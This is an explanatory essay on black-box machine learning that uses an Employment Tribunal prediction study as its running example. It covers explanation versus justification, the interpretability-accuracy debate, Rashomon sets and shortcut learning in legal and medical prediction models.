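# Black-box learning systems: why predicting decisions accurately does not explain or justify them

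## What are black-box learning systems, and what can be asked of their decisions?

A self-learning system is a computer system whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use such systems to assess loan requests, hospitals to make diagnoses, and employers to screen job applications. Many of these systems are black boxes. People can observe the inputs and outputs, but nobody, including the engineers who built the system, can follow how the inputs lead to the outputs. The problem is greatest when an output affects a decision about a person, because that person will usually want to know why the decision was made, and "why" can mean several different things.

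Suppose an employee in Britain believes her employer dismissed her unfairly and is thinking of going to the Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Her adviser types a short summary of the dispute into a program. The output is "lose", and she asks why.

The employee is invented, but models of this kind exist. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) built several from 13,253 written judgments of the tribunal, covering 33,158 separate claims. Claimants lost 48.8 per cent of those claims and won 39.5 per cent. The rest ended in other ways, such as an order to submit more evidence.

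### From old cases to a new output

The data paired a short text about each claim with its outcome, which was win, loss or other. The text named the claim in a few words (such as "discrimination due to age") and summarised the facts, typically in about 80 words. DeepSeek, a large language model, extracted the outcomes from the judgments for the 32,030 claims in the training set. A human expert read the judgments for the other 1,128 claims and labelled the outcomes by hand.

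The easiest model to describe uses three-word phrases. The researchers kept the 5,000 most frequent phrases, and the model has a number, called a weight, for each phrase and outcome. To classify a claim, the computer finds which of these phrases occur in the text and gives each a value, which is higher if the phrase is rare in the whole collection. For each outcome, it multiplies each phrase's value by its weight and adds the results. It then outputs the outcome with the highest total.

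Training sets the model's weights by reducing the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the recorded outcomes. For a model that outputs probabilities, a common choice of loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. If a claim failed and the model had given "lose" a probability of 0.7, the loss on that claim is 0.36. If the model had given it only 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The computer averages the loss over the training set, calculates which small change to each weight would lower the average, makes those changes, and repeats the process, without anyone specifying which phrases should matter.

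MYCIN, a research prototype from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, was a rule-based system. People wrote its rules by hand, and its users could see which rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Similarly, a programmer who writes "reject any claim that arrives after the deadline" can point to the line of code and to the law behind it. A learned weight can't be traced to a written rule or a law in this way, because training set it to a value that helped to lower the loss.

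A model with enough weights can store the answers in its training set, so a low training loss is weak evidence that it will predict new cases accurately. Researchers therefore hold some cases back as a test set. Watson and colleagues also kept all the claims from any one judgment together in either the training set or the test set, so that no test claim came from a dispute already in the training data. Predictive accuracy is the share of test cases for which the model's output matches the recorded outcome.

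That share has to be judged against a baseline. Bex and Prakken (2020), in *The legal prediction industry*, give the example of criminal courts that convict in more than 90 per cent of the cases they decide, so that always answering "guilty" predicts their verdicts with over 90 per cent accuracy. In the tribunal data, always answering "lose" would be right 48.8 per cent of the time. Watson and colleagues use a measure that gives such constant answers a low score. They calculate precision *P* and recall *R* for each outcome. For losses, precision is the share of predicted losses that did lose, and recall is the share of actual losses that the model predicted. They combine the two into a score F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and then average the scores for the three outcomes. Always answering "lose" scores about 0.66 on losses and zero on the other two outcomes, an average of roughly 0.22. The best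 model scored 0.62, which is far better, but it still misclassified a great many claims.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise, complexity

If the employee asks to see how the program works, the company that sells it may refuse and call it a trade secret. Somebody may well still understand the program, and a court order could make the company share what it knows.

Or the company agrees and sends her a table of 5,000 phrases and their weights. She lacks the expertise to understand it, but a statistician could show her in an afternoon which phrases in her summary pushed the total towards "lose".

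Complexity is a harder obstacle because neither disclosure nor expertise removes it. Watson and colleagues also gave their case summaries to DeepSeek itself, with instructions to return win, lose or other. DeepSeek is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights. An expert who does so has the whole mechanism on her own machine, and every step in it is ordinary arithmetic. But the model has billions of interacting weights, and hardly any of them has a meaning that can be stated apart from the rest. She can rerun the computation and get the same answer, but she cannot explain, in terms a person could follow, why that answer came out. Opacity through complexity makes a system a black box in the strict sense, and it is the subject of everything that follows. A commercial product may also be secret, but a law that forces disclosure will remove only the secrecy.

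The phrase table, by contrast, is an interpretable model, meaning one simple or structured enough for a person to follow its computation. For a black box, the usual substitute is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training without changing the model. For example, the method may alter the input slightly and record how the output changes. Such an explanation can be wrong about the model. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it correctly describes what produced the output. An explanation of the phrase table's output leaves little room for this kind of error because it can simply be the sum itself.

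### Four questions in one "why"

*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) lists several answers to the question "Why is that car red?" that could all be true at once: the car reflects light of roughly 625 to 740 nanometres, someone painted it red, and the dealer had nothing else in stock. Which of these explains anything depends on who is asking and for what purpose. The paper also describes a bank that tells a rejected applicant only that the algorithm's output was "no". This is a reason for the refusal in a thin sense, but it gives the applicant no more insight than "because I said so" gives a child.

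The employee could be asking any of the following.

| Her question | A possible answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen? | The claim will probably fail. | Wait for the ruling. |
| What in the model produced this output? | The phrase "claimant failed to" carries a large weight towards "lose". | Delete the phrase and run the model again. |
| What in the world makes it true that the claim will fail? | She missed the deadline, and the tribunal will dismiss the claim for that. | Look into the dispute and the tribunal's practice. |
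| Would it be right to reject the claim? | No: the employer did treat her unlawfully. | Argue from the law and the facts. |

It is easy to answer one of these questions without answering the others. An adviser who knows only that the program's "lose" outputs have proved correct seven times in ten can tell the employee her odds and nothing more. Watson and colleagues found that the phrase in the table, "claimant failed to", was among the strong signals for a loss. It is the kind of phrase a judge writes after deciding against someone, and the researchers' summaries came from judgments that already contained the result. The phrase can fully account for the model's output, but no tribunal ever rejected a claim because a summary contained it. If the adviser writes that the claimant failed to attend a meeting, the phrase will still push the employee's total towards "lose".

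The true cause of a failure also does not show that the claim deserved to fail. Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair (2026) note in *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance* that the tribunal can dismiss a claim at any stage for technical failures. In their data, Watson and colleagues count as losses the claims that failed on their merits, those that the tribunal struck out and those that claimants withdrew or settled. An output of "lose" may therefore group the employee with people who had no case, people who ran out of money and people whose employers paid them to stop. She may also have an excellent legal argument that the tribunal does not accept.

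An explanation describes why the system produced an output, while a justification shows why the decision is right by the standards that govern it. The table of weights can give the employee a fully detailed explanation without providing any justification.

Besold and Uckelman use "explanation" more loosely. They require a practical explanation to be relevant to the purpose of the question and to enable the hearer to act in a more informed way, but it need only be approximately true. That seems reasonable for a teacher simplifying physics, but it is riskier for a litigant, who might get a helpful-sounding but inaccurate account of what produced the output and have no way to notice.

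### Reasons that move and reasons that count

Philosophers make a similar distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, for which somebody in fact acts. In its example, a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for a Chancellor to introduce it. A corrupt Chancellor might instead introduce it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That motivating reason does not count in favour of the tax, but the tax could still be good policy. Similarly, a judge who rejects a claim out of dislike for the claimant may still reach the result the law requires.

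A single normative reason is not enough to justify a decision, because there can also be reasons against it. If a joke is funny but will embarrass someone, there is a reason to tell it and a reason not to, and a justification for telling it has to take both into account.

The encyclopedia entry also separates what motivates an agent from what explains the action. Othello kills his wife Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, his belief in it explains the killing, and nothing counts in favour of killing her. This third category, the explanatory reason, is useful for machines. A weight explains an output much as a flat battery explains why a car will not start, and we don't have to suppose that the phrase table had a motive. Whether a more elaborate system could have motivating reasons is a harder question, but we can ask what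 caused its output without answering it.

Justification also requires a standard by which a decision can be right or wrong, not merely usual or unexpected. Philosophers call the property of setting such a standard normativity, and employment law has it. A regularity in past rulings is not normative by itself, because a tribunal that breaks the pattern has done something surprising but not necessarily mistaken.

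### Estimating a fact and predicting a decision

The significance of a high accuracy figure depends on what the recorded outcomes represent. Bex and Prakken distinguish two kinds of system. Algorithmic experts estimate a fact that a judge or human specialist would otherwise have to estimate, such as how much nitrogen a proposed activity will emit. Outcome predictors, or decision predictors, output the decision that a person or court would take.

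*On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* (Bex and Prakken, 2021) states that "Correctly predicting a decision is not the same as predicting a correct decision", and illustrates this with a medical comparison. A program that classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or harmless does the same job as a dermatologist. A laboratory can check both by examining the cells under a microscope, so it makes sense to say that the program is better than the doctor. A different program could instead be built to predict what the doctor, working without a microscope, would say. If she misdiagnoses 10 of 100 moles, a perfect predictor of her diagnoses scores 100 per cent against her records but is wrong about those 10 moles. A perfect detector of cancer scores only 90 per cent against the same records, because it disagrees with her about the 10 she got wrong.

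The boundary between predicting facts and predicting decisions is less clear than in the mole example. Bex and Prakken place the prediction of reoffending on the factual side, since it can later be seen whether a released prisoner commits another crime. But the available record is often one of arrests or convictions, which are decisions by police officers and courts. It is therefore useful to ask who produced the labels for any such system, and how.

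The tribunal model's score of 0.62 measures agreement with the tribunal's decisions, including its mistakes. The expert who labelled the 1,128 test claims read each judgment to establish what the tribunal had decided, and nobody assessed whether it had decided well. There is also no independent test, comparable to examination under a microscope, that could show whether a ruling was correct. An appeal court can overturn a ruling, but its judgment is also a decision.

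## Why can an accurate model be impossible to read?

A person can follow the phrase table but not DeepSeek, but the training loss does not depend on how readable a model is. The loss, −ln *p*, is calculated only from the probability *p* that the model gave to the outcome that occurred, so a model with five rules and a model with five billion weights have the same loss if they give the same probabilities.

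A designer who wants a readable model therefore has to make readability a separate goal. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) does this for decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, where the tree gives its output. One of the paper's algorithms adds a penalty of 0.01 to the error rate for every leaf, so it keeps an extra leaf only if that leaf removes about one percentage point of error. Without such a penalty, the computer will keep any complication that lowers the loss.

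### Interactions and ensembles

The phrase table gives each phrase a fixed effect, but the effect of one fact often depends on another. Filing late usually defeats a claim, but it matters much less if the tribunal has extended the deadline. This dependence is called an interaction, and the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of features. With 50 features, there are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs and 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 groups of three. Checking them all at one minute each would take about 347 hours. A flexible model won't use every interaction, but it can use any of them, so a reader doesn't know in advance which ones to skip.

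Combining models makes the result harder to read. A small decision tree is easy to follow. A random forest trains many trees on different samples of the data and averages their outputs. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. A person can read any single tree in either kind of model, but the output depends on all of them.

Competition for accuracy pushes designers toward models that are hard to read. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets. For most kinds, they tried 200 random settings and combined the resulting models in a weighted average. Each of those models was usually a combination of eight models trained on different parts of the data. Without the weighted averaging, the top three kinds of model would all have done worse than the fourth.

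### One unit, several concepts

Neural networks are also hard to read because a single unit may not stand for a single concept, such as "the claim was late". A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, applies a simple function to the total (such as replacing a negative number with zero) and passes the answer on. A network can represent more concepts than it has units if each concept is a pattern across several units, and this can lower the loss.

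A small invented example shows how. Suppose two units have to carry three concepts, as follows.

| Concept present | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| The claim was late | 1 | 0 |
| The claimant had no lawyer | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| The employer offered to settle | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To find out whether the claimant had no lawyer, a later unit multiplies the two values by −0.5 and 0.87 and adds the results. If that concept is present, the total is about 1. If only the late claim is present, the total is −0.5, and if only the settlement offer is present, it is also about −0.5. The later unit replaces both negative numbers with zero, so it responds to the right concept and ignores the other two. This works well as long as the concepts seldom occur together. (If all three are present, their values cancel out and the information is lost.)

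The first unit reacts to all three concepts, and the lack of a lawyer is spread over both units, so no label would be correct for either one. Real networks have thousands of units or more in many layers, and researchers who study the internals of language models have only partly untangled such mixtures.

The concepts in my table are also easier to understand than those a real network learns, because I chose ones that already have names. Training can produce concepts that have none. For example, a network may combine the length of a summary, the tense of its verbs and a few job titles into one internal value because that value helps to predict the outcome. Lawyers have no word for this combination, and it may be a shortcut, a feature that should have no bearing on the question.

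### The Rashomon set

We can't tell from a model's accuracy which features it relies on. Suppose that in the recorded cases, every claimant who filed late had no lawyer, and every claimant who filed on time had one. Let *x* be 1 if the claim was late and 0 otherwise, and let *y* be 1 if the claimant had no lawyer and 0 otherwise. One model predicts a loss when *x* = 1, and another when *y* = 1. Since *x* = *y* in every case, the two models give the same output. So does a model that predicts a loss when *wx* + (1 − *w*)*y* = 1, for any weight *w*. There are infinitely many such models, and they are all equally accurate on these cases.

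Now the employee files late, but with a lawyer. The first model outputs "lose" and the second outputs "win". We could not have chosen between the models by testing them on the old cases, because both gave the same output on every one.

Real features rarely coincide so exactly, but a weaker form of the problem remains. Two models might each classify 800 of 1,000 test claims correctly, with both right on the same 750, both wrong on another 150, and each right on a different half of the remaining 100. They would have identical accuracy and agree on 90 per cent of claims, but for 100 people the output would depend on which model the company happened to choose.

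The statistician Leo Breiman described this situation in 2001. He called it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and several co-workers give a formal definition in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021). Take a class of models *F*, such as all decision trees with at most ten leaves, and let *f*\* be the model in it with the lowest training loss. The Rashomon set contains every model *f* in the class for which

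Loss(*f*) ≤ Loss(*f*\*) + ε.

The analyst chooses ε. The recommended value is small enough that the extra loss would make no practical difference, but otherwise as large as possible, because a larger set gives more models to choose from.

Computers can now list or map the whole set for some classes of model. *Falling Trees* (2026) describes experiments with two programs that do this for small decision trees. An analyst can then pick a tree for another quality, such as needing few questions to reach an answer for the people at highest risk.

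### Does accuracy require opacity?

Breiman's *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* described a divide among people who analyse data. One culture assumed a form for the process that produced the data, usually a simple equation with some random variation, and drew conclusions from its coefficients. The other treated the process as unknown and looked for any function that predicted well. Breiman sided with the second culture. He used the Rashomon effect to argue against the first, since two statisticians could fit different equations to the same data, pass all the usual checks and draw opposite conclusions about nature.

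Leo Breiman thought the most accurate models would generally be complex and hard to understand, a problem he called the Occam dilemma. He had helped invent CART, a standard method for growing decision trees, and he gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. His random forests predicted better, but he accepted that doctors could not interpret fifty trees joined together.

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Rudin called it a myth that there is "necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability". For high-stakes decisions, she advised using a model that people can read from the start, instead of training a black box and relying on a post hoc explanation that may misrepresent how it works.

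In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) recalls that from 2007 her team tried to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes from dispatchers' notes and cable records, some of which dated from the 1880s. Complex methods predicted no better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. The power company's engineers could also read the simpler model and point out problems in the data, and fixing those problems improved the predictions.

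Bruce Hoadley, one of Breiman's critics, reported something similar in 2001. He designed credit scores at Fair Isaac and found that all his models with 27 to 36 features performed equally well on the test sample. His best scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had built for the same data. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm, at least for noisy problems.

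Noise here means that cases with identical features can have different outcomes. If two prisoners with the same record are released and only one reoffends, a model that uses only the record can't be right about both. Rudin argues that noise leads to simple models. It makes losses vary more, so complicated models do worse on new cases than on the training set. The analyst then switches to a simpler class of models, and a larger share of that class performs about equally well. Simple functions can also approximate complicated ones, so a large set of good models from a complicated class is likely to include a simple model or have one very close by.

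The last step has a mathematical form, which Semenova, Rudin and Parr give in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019). Suppose that moving a distance *d* from the best complicated model *f*\* changes the loss by at most *Kd*, for some constant *K*. If a simple model *g* lies at distance *d*, then

Loss(*g*) ≤ Loss(*f*\*) + *Kd*.

So if *Kd* is no larger than ε, *g* belongs to the Rashomon set. For instance, if *K* = 2 and *d* = 0.01, the simple model's loss is at most 0.02 higher. They also show that *g* will probably do about as well on new cases as on the training set, since simple classes are less prone to overfitting.

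I think the weak point is the assumption that some simple model is almost as accurate as the best one. The conclusion follows if that is true, but a large Rashomon set doesn't establish it by itself, because a thousand equally accurate neural networks could all be unreadable. Rudin's argument makes a simple model likely under certain conditions, but we have to find out by experiment whether one exists for a particular problem.

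### How readable models compute

Whether a simple model can be accurate also depends on what counts as simple. Rudin suspects that Breiman had in mind only linear models and the trees that CART produces. She would include any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, which allows more powerful models.

A **sparse rule list** is a short series of conditions that the computer checks in order. The first condition that holds determines the output. An invented list for the tribunal might be:

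1. If the claim arrived late and the tribunal gave no extension, output "lose".
2. Otherwise, if the employer gave no reason for the dismissal, output "win".
3. Otherwise, output "lose".

The full explanation of an output is the rule that applied and the earlier rules that did not. A rule can contain an interaction, as the first one does, but a short list can hold only a few interactions.

An **additive model** has one curve for each feature. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) presents it as a linear model in which functions replace the fixed weights. The score is

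*b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ),

where *b* is a constant and each *f* is a curve that the computer has fitted to the data. Take a model of reoffending with a constant of −1.0. If the curve for age gives +0.8 at 22, and the curve for earlier convictions gives +0.6 at three, the total is 0.4. The standard conversion 1/(1 + e^−0.4) turns this into a probability of about 0.60. A linear model would have to raise or lower the score by the same amount for every year of age. With a curve, the risk can fall through a person's twenties and then level off, which Rudin considers far more realistic.

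A reader can inspect both the curves and the sum, but they explain only the score. Rudin notes that past crimes help predict future ones without causing them.

Additive models can't represent some patterns. Suppose the correct score is 1 when exactly one of two conditions holds, and 0 when neither or both do. Then *f*₁(0) + *f*₂(0) and *f*₁(1) + *f*₂(1) must both equal 0, so the four terms add up to 0. But *f*₁(0) + *f*₂(1) and *f*₁(1) + *f*₂(0) must both equal 1, so the same four terms add up to 2. No curves can satisfy both requirements. A popular version, the Explainable Boosting Machine, can represent this pattern because it adds a limited number of terms for pairs of features. Each of these terms is still easy to draw, but the model can't represent interactions among many features.

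A **concept bottleneck model** is meant for inputs such as photographs, where a single pixel means nothing to a reader. A first stage, usually a neural network, turns the image into scores for concepts that people have named. A second stage predicts the label from those scores alone. For a photograph of a bird, the first stage might give high scores to "red wing" and "curved beak", and the second would use them to predict the species. Someone who sees that the first stage got the wing colour wrong can correct it and run the second stage again. The step from pixels to "red wing" is still a black box, though, and Schwartz and colleagues point out that the second stage is often a neural network too.

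### What happens on tables

The evidence for readable models is strongest for tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a variable, as in a spreadsheet of loan applications. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work from more than 15 years earlier in which the statistician David Hand found that simple models often achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones.

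Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, tested seven kinds of additive model against seven commonly used models on 20 tabular datasets, using 68,500 training runs. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" for such data. This leaves room for a small gap, and *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports one, with a black box scoring 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so the black box would order about 17 more pairs correctly out of 1,000.

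Schwartz and colleagues found that making more of a model's decisions readable lowered its accuracy only slightly. Their models use a readable tree for some cases and defer the rest to a black box, and the tree determines which cases to defer. They compared four ways of building the tree, averaging results over 15 datasets. When the tree had to handle at least a quarter of the cases, average accuracy was between 85.1 and 86.1 per cent. When it had to handle at least three quarters, accuracy fell by between 1.4 and 2.1 percentage points, depending on the method.

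However, black boxes have improved since most of this debate took place. Although Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems, tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on many tables, now outperform boosted trees on many datasets. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical gain at 2 to 4 percentage points. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), one of these models averaged 0.854 across 49 classification datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees. A readable model that matches XGBoost may therefore still perform worse than the best black box.

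Part of this gain may be compatible with a more readable model. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a foundation model whose final step was changed so that each prediction is a weighted average of the recorded outcomes in the training set, with weights that anyone can look up. On 55 datasets it reached 82.88 per cent accuracy, within 0.2 per cent of the model it was based on. Users can see which old cases counted and by how much, but the earlier layers, which determine which cases count as similar, remain unreadable.

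I am cautious about all of these averages because they depend heavily on the choice of datasets. Erickson and colleagues went through 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept only 51. They rejected the others for reasons including duplication, poor quality and the lack of a real prediction task.

Readability also has no agreed unit. *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls the existence of the trade-off "contentious" and names this lack of an objective measure as one reason. Researchers can compare two trees by counting their leaves, or two equations by counting their terms, but nobody can say how many leaves are as hard to understand as one curve. A graph of accuracy against readability therefore has no well-defined scale for readability.

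### What happens on images and text

Rudin does not claim that simple models can match neural networks at recognising images or processing language. She regards these as problems without noise, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. When there is little noise, many of the finer details that a complex model picks up are real, so her argument for replacing it with a simple one is much weaker.

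Schwartz and colleagues used a standard collection of bird photographs with 200 species and 112 named concepts. They grew a tree with at most eight questions on any path, which allows up to 2⁸ = 256 leaves, enough for every species. They compared it with a concept bottleneck model whose second stage is a network of about 60,000 weights. The tree could handle 57 per cent of the images, with a black box taking the other 43 per cent, before their combined accuracy dropped below that of the bottleneck model. That is a modest target, because bottleneck models tend to be less accurate than an unrestricted black box. Even for the 57 per cent, the tree's explanation begins with the concepts and leaves out how the network found them in the picture.

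Some evidence suggests that a model can be made easier to read without losing accuracy. Rudin and her co-workers report in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that networks designed to compare an image with earlier examples were as accurate as unrestricted ones. These networks are easier to follow than ordinary ones, but still much harder to follow than a rule list that fits on an index card.

The tribunal's claims don't fit neatly into either group. The input is text, which neural networks handle well. But the outcome is noisy, because an 80-word summary leaves out much of what the tribunal heard, and two claims with nearly the same summary can end differently. Someone could turn the text into a table by recording whether each claim was late, whether the claimant had a lawyer, and so on. A readable model could then work from the table, but it would have only the facts that person chose to record.

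### When no simple model turns up

Even for data in tables, an equally accurate simple model may not exist. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models remain competitive on such data, particularly on small datasets, but lose accuracy where interactions among many features dominate. In other cases, a good simple model may exist but nobody can find it. Finding the best decision tree is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast in every case, and the work can grow explosively with the number of features. When Schwartz and colleagues tried an exact search on 20 datasets, it ran out of memory on the two largest.

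Rudin answers that computers have become much better at finding good trees. CART picks one question at a time and never revises earlier choices, so it can miss a good tree, and Rudin says Breiman was wrong to judge all trees by the ones CART found. She says current programs can find small, accurate trees within minutes, even for large datasets. This need not conflict with the memory failures, because a program can find a very good tree without proving that it is the best.

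But recent tests only partly support the idea that better searching yields better predictions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 tabular datasets. The trees from an optimising program were much smaller than ordinary trees, which made them easier to read. Their accuracy was about the same, though slightly lower, and they took roughly 100 times as long to train. Schwartz and colleagues likewise found that the average accuracies of exact search and CART were within 0.6 percentage points of each other. Exact search was clearly better on three artificial problems in which, as in the "exactly one of two conditions" example, no feature is informative by itself.

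Another option is to train the black box first and then compress it into rules. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018) warned in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* that rules meant to imitate a whole black box are often either too crude to be accurate or too complex to read. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) compares several ways of reducing a forest to a smaller model and finds that the compact versions may omit relevant structure.

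Breiman's experience with CART shows that a failed search doesn't prove there was nothing to find. An analyst also has little basis for choosing in advance which readable method to try. Billa and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two methods would do better on a dataset, based on properties such as its size and balance. This worked well for predicting quantities but mostly failed for sorting cases into classes, such as wins and losses. Their study also didn't include any black boxes, so it didn't measure how much accuracy a readable model would lose. For a new classification problem, the analyst has to train several readable models and a good black box, and compare their accuracy on her own data.

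## Does accurate prediction show that a model has found the real reasons?

If the analyst makes this comparison and picks the most accurate model, she will know how often its output matches the recorded outcome. That accuracy doesn't show which features produce the matches, because equally accurate models can use quite different features.

A good score can be misleading, as an old case from animal psychology shows. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans tapped out his answers with a hoof and was usually right, even when strangers asked the questions. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found in experiments that Hans mostly failed when the questioner did not know the answer or stood where the horse could not see him. Hans was reacting to small movements that people unknowingly made when the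 taps reached the right number.

Researchers call it a "Clever Hans" effect when a model's accuracy comes from a cue that nobody meant it to use. Models come to rely on such cues through shortcut learning. The loss does not discourage this, so training will give more weight to any cue that helps predict the recorded outcome, whether or not a doctor or lawyer would accept it as a reason.

The best-known medical example dates from the 1990s, when American researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model consisted of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment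 brought their death rate below that of other patients. The researchers decided against using the network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might contain others that nobody could read. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, described the episode with several colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

The rule was true of the records, and a test set from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. Suppose 20 per cent of asthma patients would die with ordinary care and 5 per cent with intensive care. If they all get intensive care, the records show only the 5 per cent death rate, however many patients the researchers add. The rule becomes false when a hospital acts on it and sends these patients home, because that removes the treatment that kept them alive.

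### Two hundred phrases

Watson and colleagues tested whether their Employment Tribunal models relied on shortcuts, because the case summaries could contain hints of the result from the finished judgments, even though the instructions for writing them were designed to leave it out.

They compared three classes of model. The first, which included the phrase table, added up weighted words or phrases. The second used a small language network to turn each text into a list of numbers and a simple classifier to sort the lists into win, loss and other. The third was DeepSeek, which answered directly, with either no examples or five solved ones in its instructions. Models in the first two classes scored up to 0.62. DeepSeek scored 0.47 without examples and 0.54 with them.

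Two law PhD students who specialised in employment law also predicted the outcomes from the same texts, and they scored about 0.51. (The paper claims that every model beat the students, but its figure for DeepSeek without examples is lower than theirs.) The students had no chance to study 32,030 solved cases first, so the comparison was not quite even. Still, a program that beats two specialists in employment law at predicting the outcomes of employment claims sounds as if it has learned some employment law.

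Human annotators then marked the test claims whose text gave away the result. At least one of two annotators marked 289 of the 1,128 claims, about a quarter. Nearly all the trained classifiers did better on these claims than on the rest. The exception was a model that counted single words and so couldn't detect a phrase such as "was unfairly dismissed" as a unit.

To find out how much the giveaways mattered, Watson and colleagues had DeepSeek flag which of the 5,000 phrases in the phrase table plausibly disclosed the result. It flagged 200, including "sought to amend" and "respondents failed to". The researchers then trained and tested the phrase model with and without those 200. The table shows the results as macro-F1, the same averaged F1 score as before, on a scale of 0 to 100.

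| Phrases available in training | Phrases available in testing | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | All 5,000 | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged | Only the 200 flagged | 56.07 |
| All 5,000 | All except the 200 | 60.85 |
| All except the 200 | All except the 200 | 61.62 |

Using only the 200 phrases, the model still beat the law students by about five points, so outscoring human experts is no evidence of legal reasoning. But removing the phrases at test time lowered the full model's score by only 1.42 points, and retraining the model without them lowered it by 0.65. These results are compatible because other phrases give some of the same information. A text that contains "claimant failed to" will often contain other wording that suggests the claimant lost, which the model can use instead.

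The experiment is evidence that models use shortcuts when these are present, and that a useful signal remains when the most obvious ones are removed. Watson and colleagues describe what remains as genuine legal signal, which is harder to establish. The other 4,800 phrases also come from texts written after the tribunal had decided. A judge who has ruled against a claimant will select the facts that support the ruling, and a summary of those facts will favor the same outcome even without any giveaway phrase.

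The list of 200 is also rough. A law professor and a law PhD candidate independently judged a sample of 30 phrases, without seeing DeepSeek's answers, and agreed with each other on 22. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 20 and with the professor on only 16, which is hardly better than chance. One phrase on the list is "unauthorised deduction from", the start of the legal name for a common kind of wage claim. If such claims succeed more often than others, a lawyer could properly tell a client so before the hearing, and the phrase does not reveal the outcome.

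The researchers reply that their experiments needed wide coverage of the strong cues, not a perfect list. That seems fair for showing that shortcuts matter, but errors in the list affect what the two scores show. If the list includes legitimate phrases, the score of 56.07 overstates what giveaways can do alone, and if it misses some giveaways, the score of 61.62 overstates what remains without them.

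### Identifying, classifying and forecasting

Much of the confusion about predicting court decisions comes from using the word "prediction" for several tasks. In *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023), Masha Medvedeva, Martijn Wieling and Michel Vols distinguished three. In identification, the model finds the verdict in the full text of the judgment. This is useful for sorting an archive, but any patient reader could do the same. In classification, researchers remove the verdict and the model works from the rest of the judgment, such as the court's statement of the facts. In forecasting, the model may use only material that existed before the decision, such as an employee's claim form and the employer's response.

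Only forecasting would help an employee deciding whether to bring a claim. The tribunal models classify decided cases, since their summaries come from finished judgments, and most of the field does something similar. Watson and colleagues cite a later paper in which Medvedeva and Pauline McBride argue that relatively few studies predict future judgments in the strict sense. The main obstacle is that researchers can seldom get the claim forms and responses, although courts publish their judgments.

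For a 2021 study, Medvedeva and several co-workers obtained documents from the European Court of Human Rights that dated from before the judgment. Their models performed worse with these than with summaries of finished judgments. Hindsight in the summaries may not explain the whole drop. Watson and colleagues point out that the early documents may also lack facts that the court learned later and relied on, which anyone forecasting at that stage would lack too.

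Because many judgments are public, a large language model may also have been trained on the case it is supposed to predict, or on later commentary about it. Removing the verdict from the input won't help if the model's weights already store it.

A forecast made without hindsight can still rest on something other than a legal reason. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) studied 18,937 French appeal court rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. French law lists considerations for the judge but does not specify how to weigh them. Zambrano trained some models on one judge's rulings each and a general model on many judges' rulings. The best single-judge models reached an F1 score of 92.85 per cent, compared with 82.63 per cent for the general model, which had 20 to 100 times as many examples. The single-judge models also performed poorly on other judges' rulings.

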